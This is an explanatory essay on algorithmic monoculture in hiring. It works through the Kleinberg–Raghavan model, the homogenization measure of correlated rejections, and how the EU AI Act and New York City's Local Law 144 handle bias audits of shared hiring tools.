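When several firms rely on the same algorithm, its mistakes can do more damage than the same number of unrelated mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can make hiring worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than the firms' own recruiters. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

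In this invented example, there is one strong candidate and two equally weak ones. A recruiter ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The algorithm does so 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate:

| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 40.6% | 37.5% |
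| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, each has a 40.0% chance, slightly lower than if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss occurs because, with a shared ranking, the second firm to hire gets no new evaluation of the candidates. One of the firms hires the strong candidate only if the algorithm ranks that person first or second, which happens 80% of the time. With separate recruiters, the first firm hires the strong candidate 50% of the time. If it does not, the second firm's recruiter prefers the strong candidate to the remaining weak one 62.5% of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires the strong candidate 81.25% of the time (50% + 50% × 62.5%).

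Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that some level of algorithmic accuracy produces this result whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. A sufficiently accurate algorithm outweighs the loss. If the algorithm in the example ranked the strong candidate first 70% of the time and second 15% of the time, the firms' combined chance of hiring that candidate would rise to 85%.

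### Measuring repeated failure

The theorem concerns the quality of the people hired, while an applicant may care more about being rejected everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization and measure it as

H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates.

The denominator is the share of people every system would fail if the systems' failures were independent. Suppose two hiring systems each reject 20% of 1,000 applicants. If the rejections are independent, 40 applicants (4%) are rejected by both, and H is 0.04/0.04 = 1. If the systems reject exactly the same people, 200 applicants (20%) are rejected by both, and H is 0.20/0.04 = 5. Each system rejects 20% in both cases, so auditing one system at a time would miss the difference.

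An H above 1 does not prove that a shared component is responsible. If half the applicants had a 40% chance of rejection at each firm and the other half had none, two firms deciding independently would both reject 8% of applicants, giving an H of 2. Speech recognition shows a similar pattern between groups. All five commercial services had higher error rates for Black speakers in 2020, whether or not those services shared anything. To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers need to compare systems that share a component with similar systems that do not.

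H also depends on how often the systems fail. If two systems fail exactly the same people, H is 5 when they fail 20% of people and 20 when they fail 5%.

Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably increased homogenization on three datasets used in fairness research. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results in experiments with CLIP and RoBERTa. Training a new layer on a frozen model consistently produced more homogeneous failures than fine-tuning did. One plausible reason is that all applications built on a frozen model use the same representation of a person, with the same omissions, while fine-tuning lets each application change that representation.

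*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains when firms that share data can still avoid repeating each other's mistakes. Some errors depend on the random choices made during training. If a qualified applicant has a 30% chance of rejection each time a firm trains a classifier on the shared data, five separately trained classifiers will all reject that person only 0.24% of the time.

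Retraining does not help if the shared data contain nobody like the applicant. If a group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing the group entirely. The remedy is more data, since with 5,000 people the chance falls to 0.7%.

These results come from theory and benchmarks, so they do not show how often real applicants face the same rejection everywhere. But it could happen, because many employers use the same hiring software. Bommasani and colleagues report that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, used HireVue in 2021. They also cite a study of human hiring in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who meets a biased recruiter at one firm can therefore often find a fairer one elsewhere, but may lose that chance if the firms share software.

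### What the law requires developers and employers to test

The EU AI Act and New York City's law on hiring tools apply most of their bias-testing requirements to the application. Since August 2, 2025, the EU Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document their training and testing, including any methods for detecting identifiable biases. They must also inform firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits. The Act does not prescribe a bias test for these models, although developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them for systemic risks, which can include effects on fundamental rights.

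The Act is more specific about high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications. The provider must examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and document the system's accuracy for the groups on which it is meant to be used. The provider also needs a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access, which could make attribution easier. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, with hiring tools delayed until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so a provider would need to check the text in force for the current date.

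New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on July 5, 2023, applies to the hiring tool, not the underlying model. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of these, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It also does not require the auditor to compare error rates, so an audit could miss a tool that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

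Employers that use the same tool can share an audit. The city's rules allow an employer to rely on other employers' data if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide opposite disparities. If the tool selects 20% of women and 40% of men at one firm, and 40% of women and 20% of men at another, the combined ratio of their selection rates is 1 when the firms have equal numbers of applicants. Neither law requires anyone to check whether the same applicants fail at every firm.
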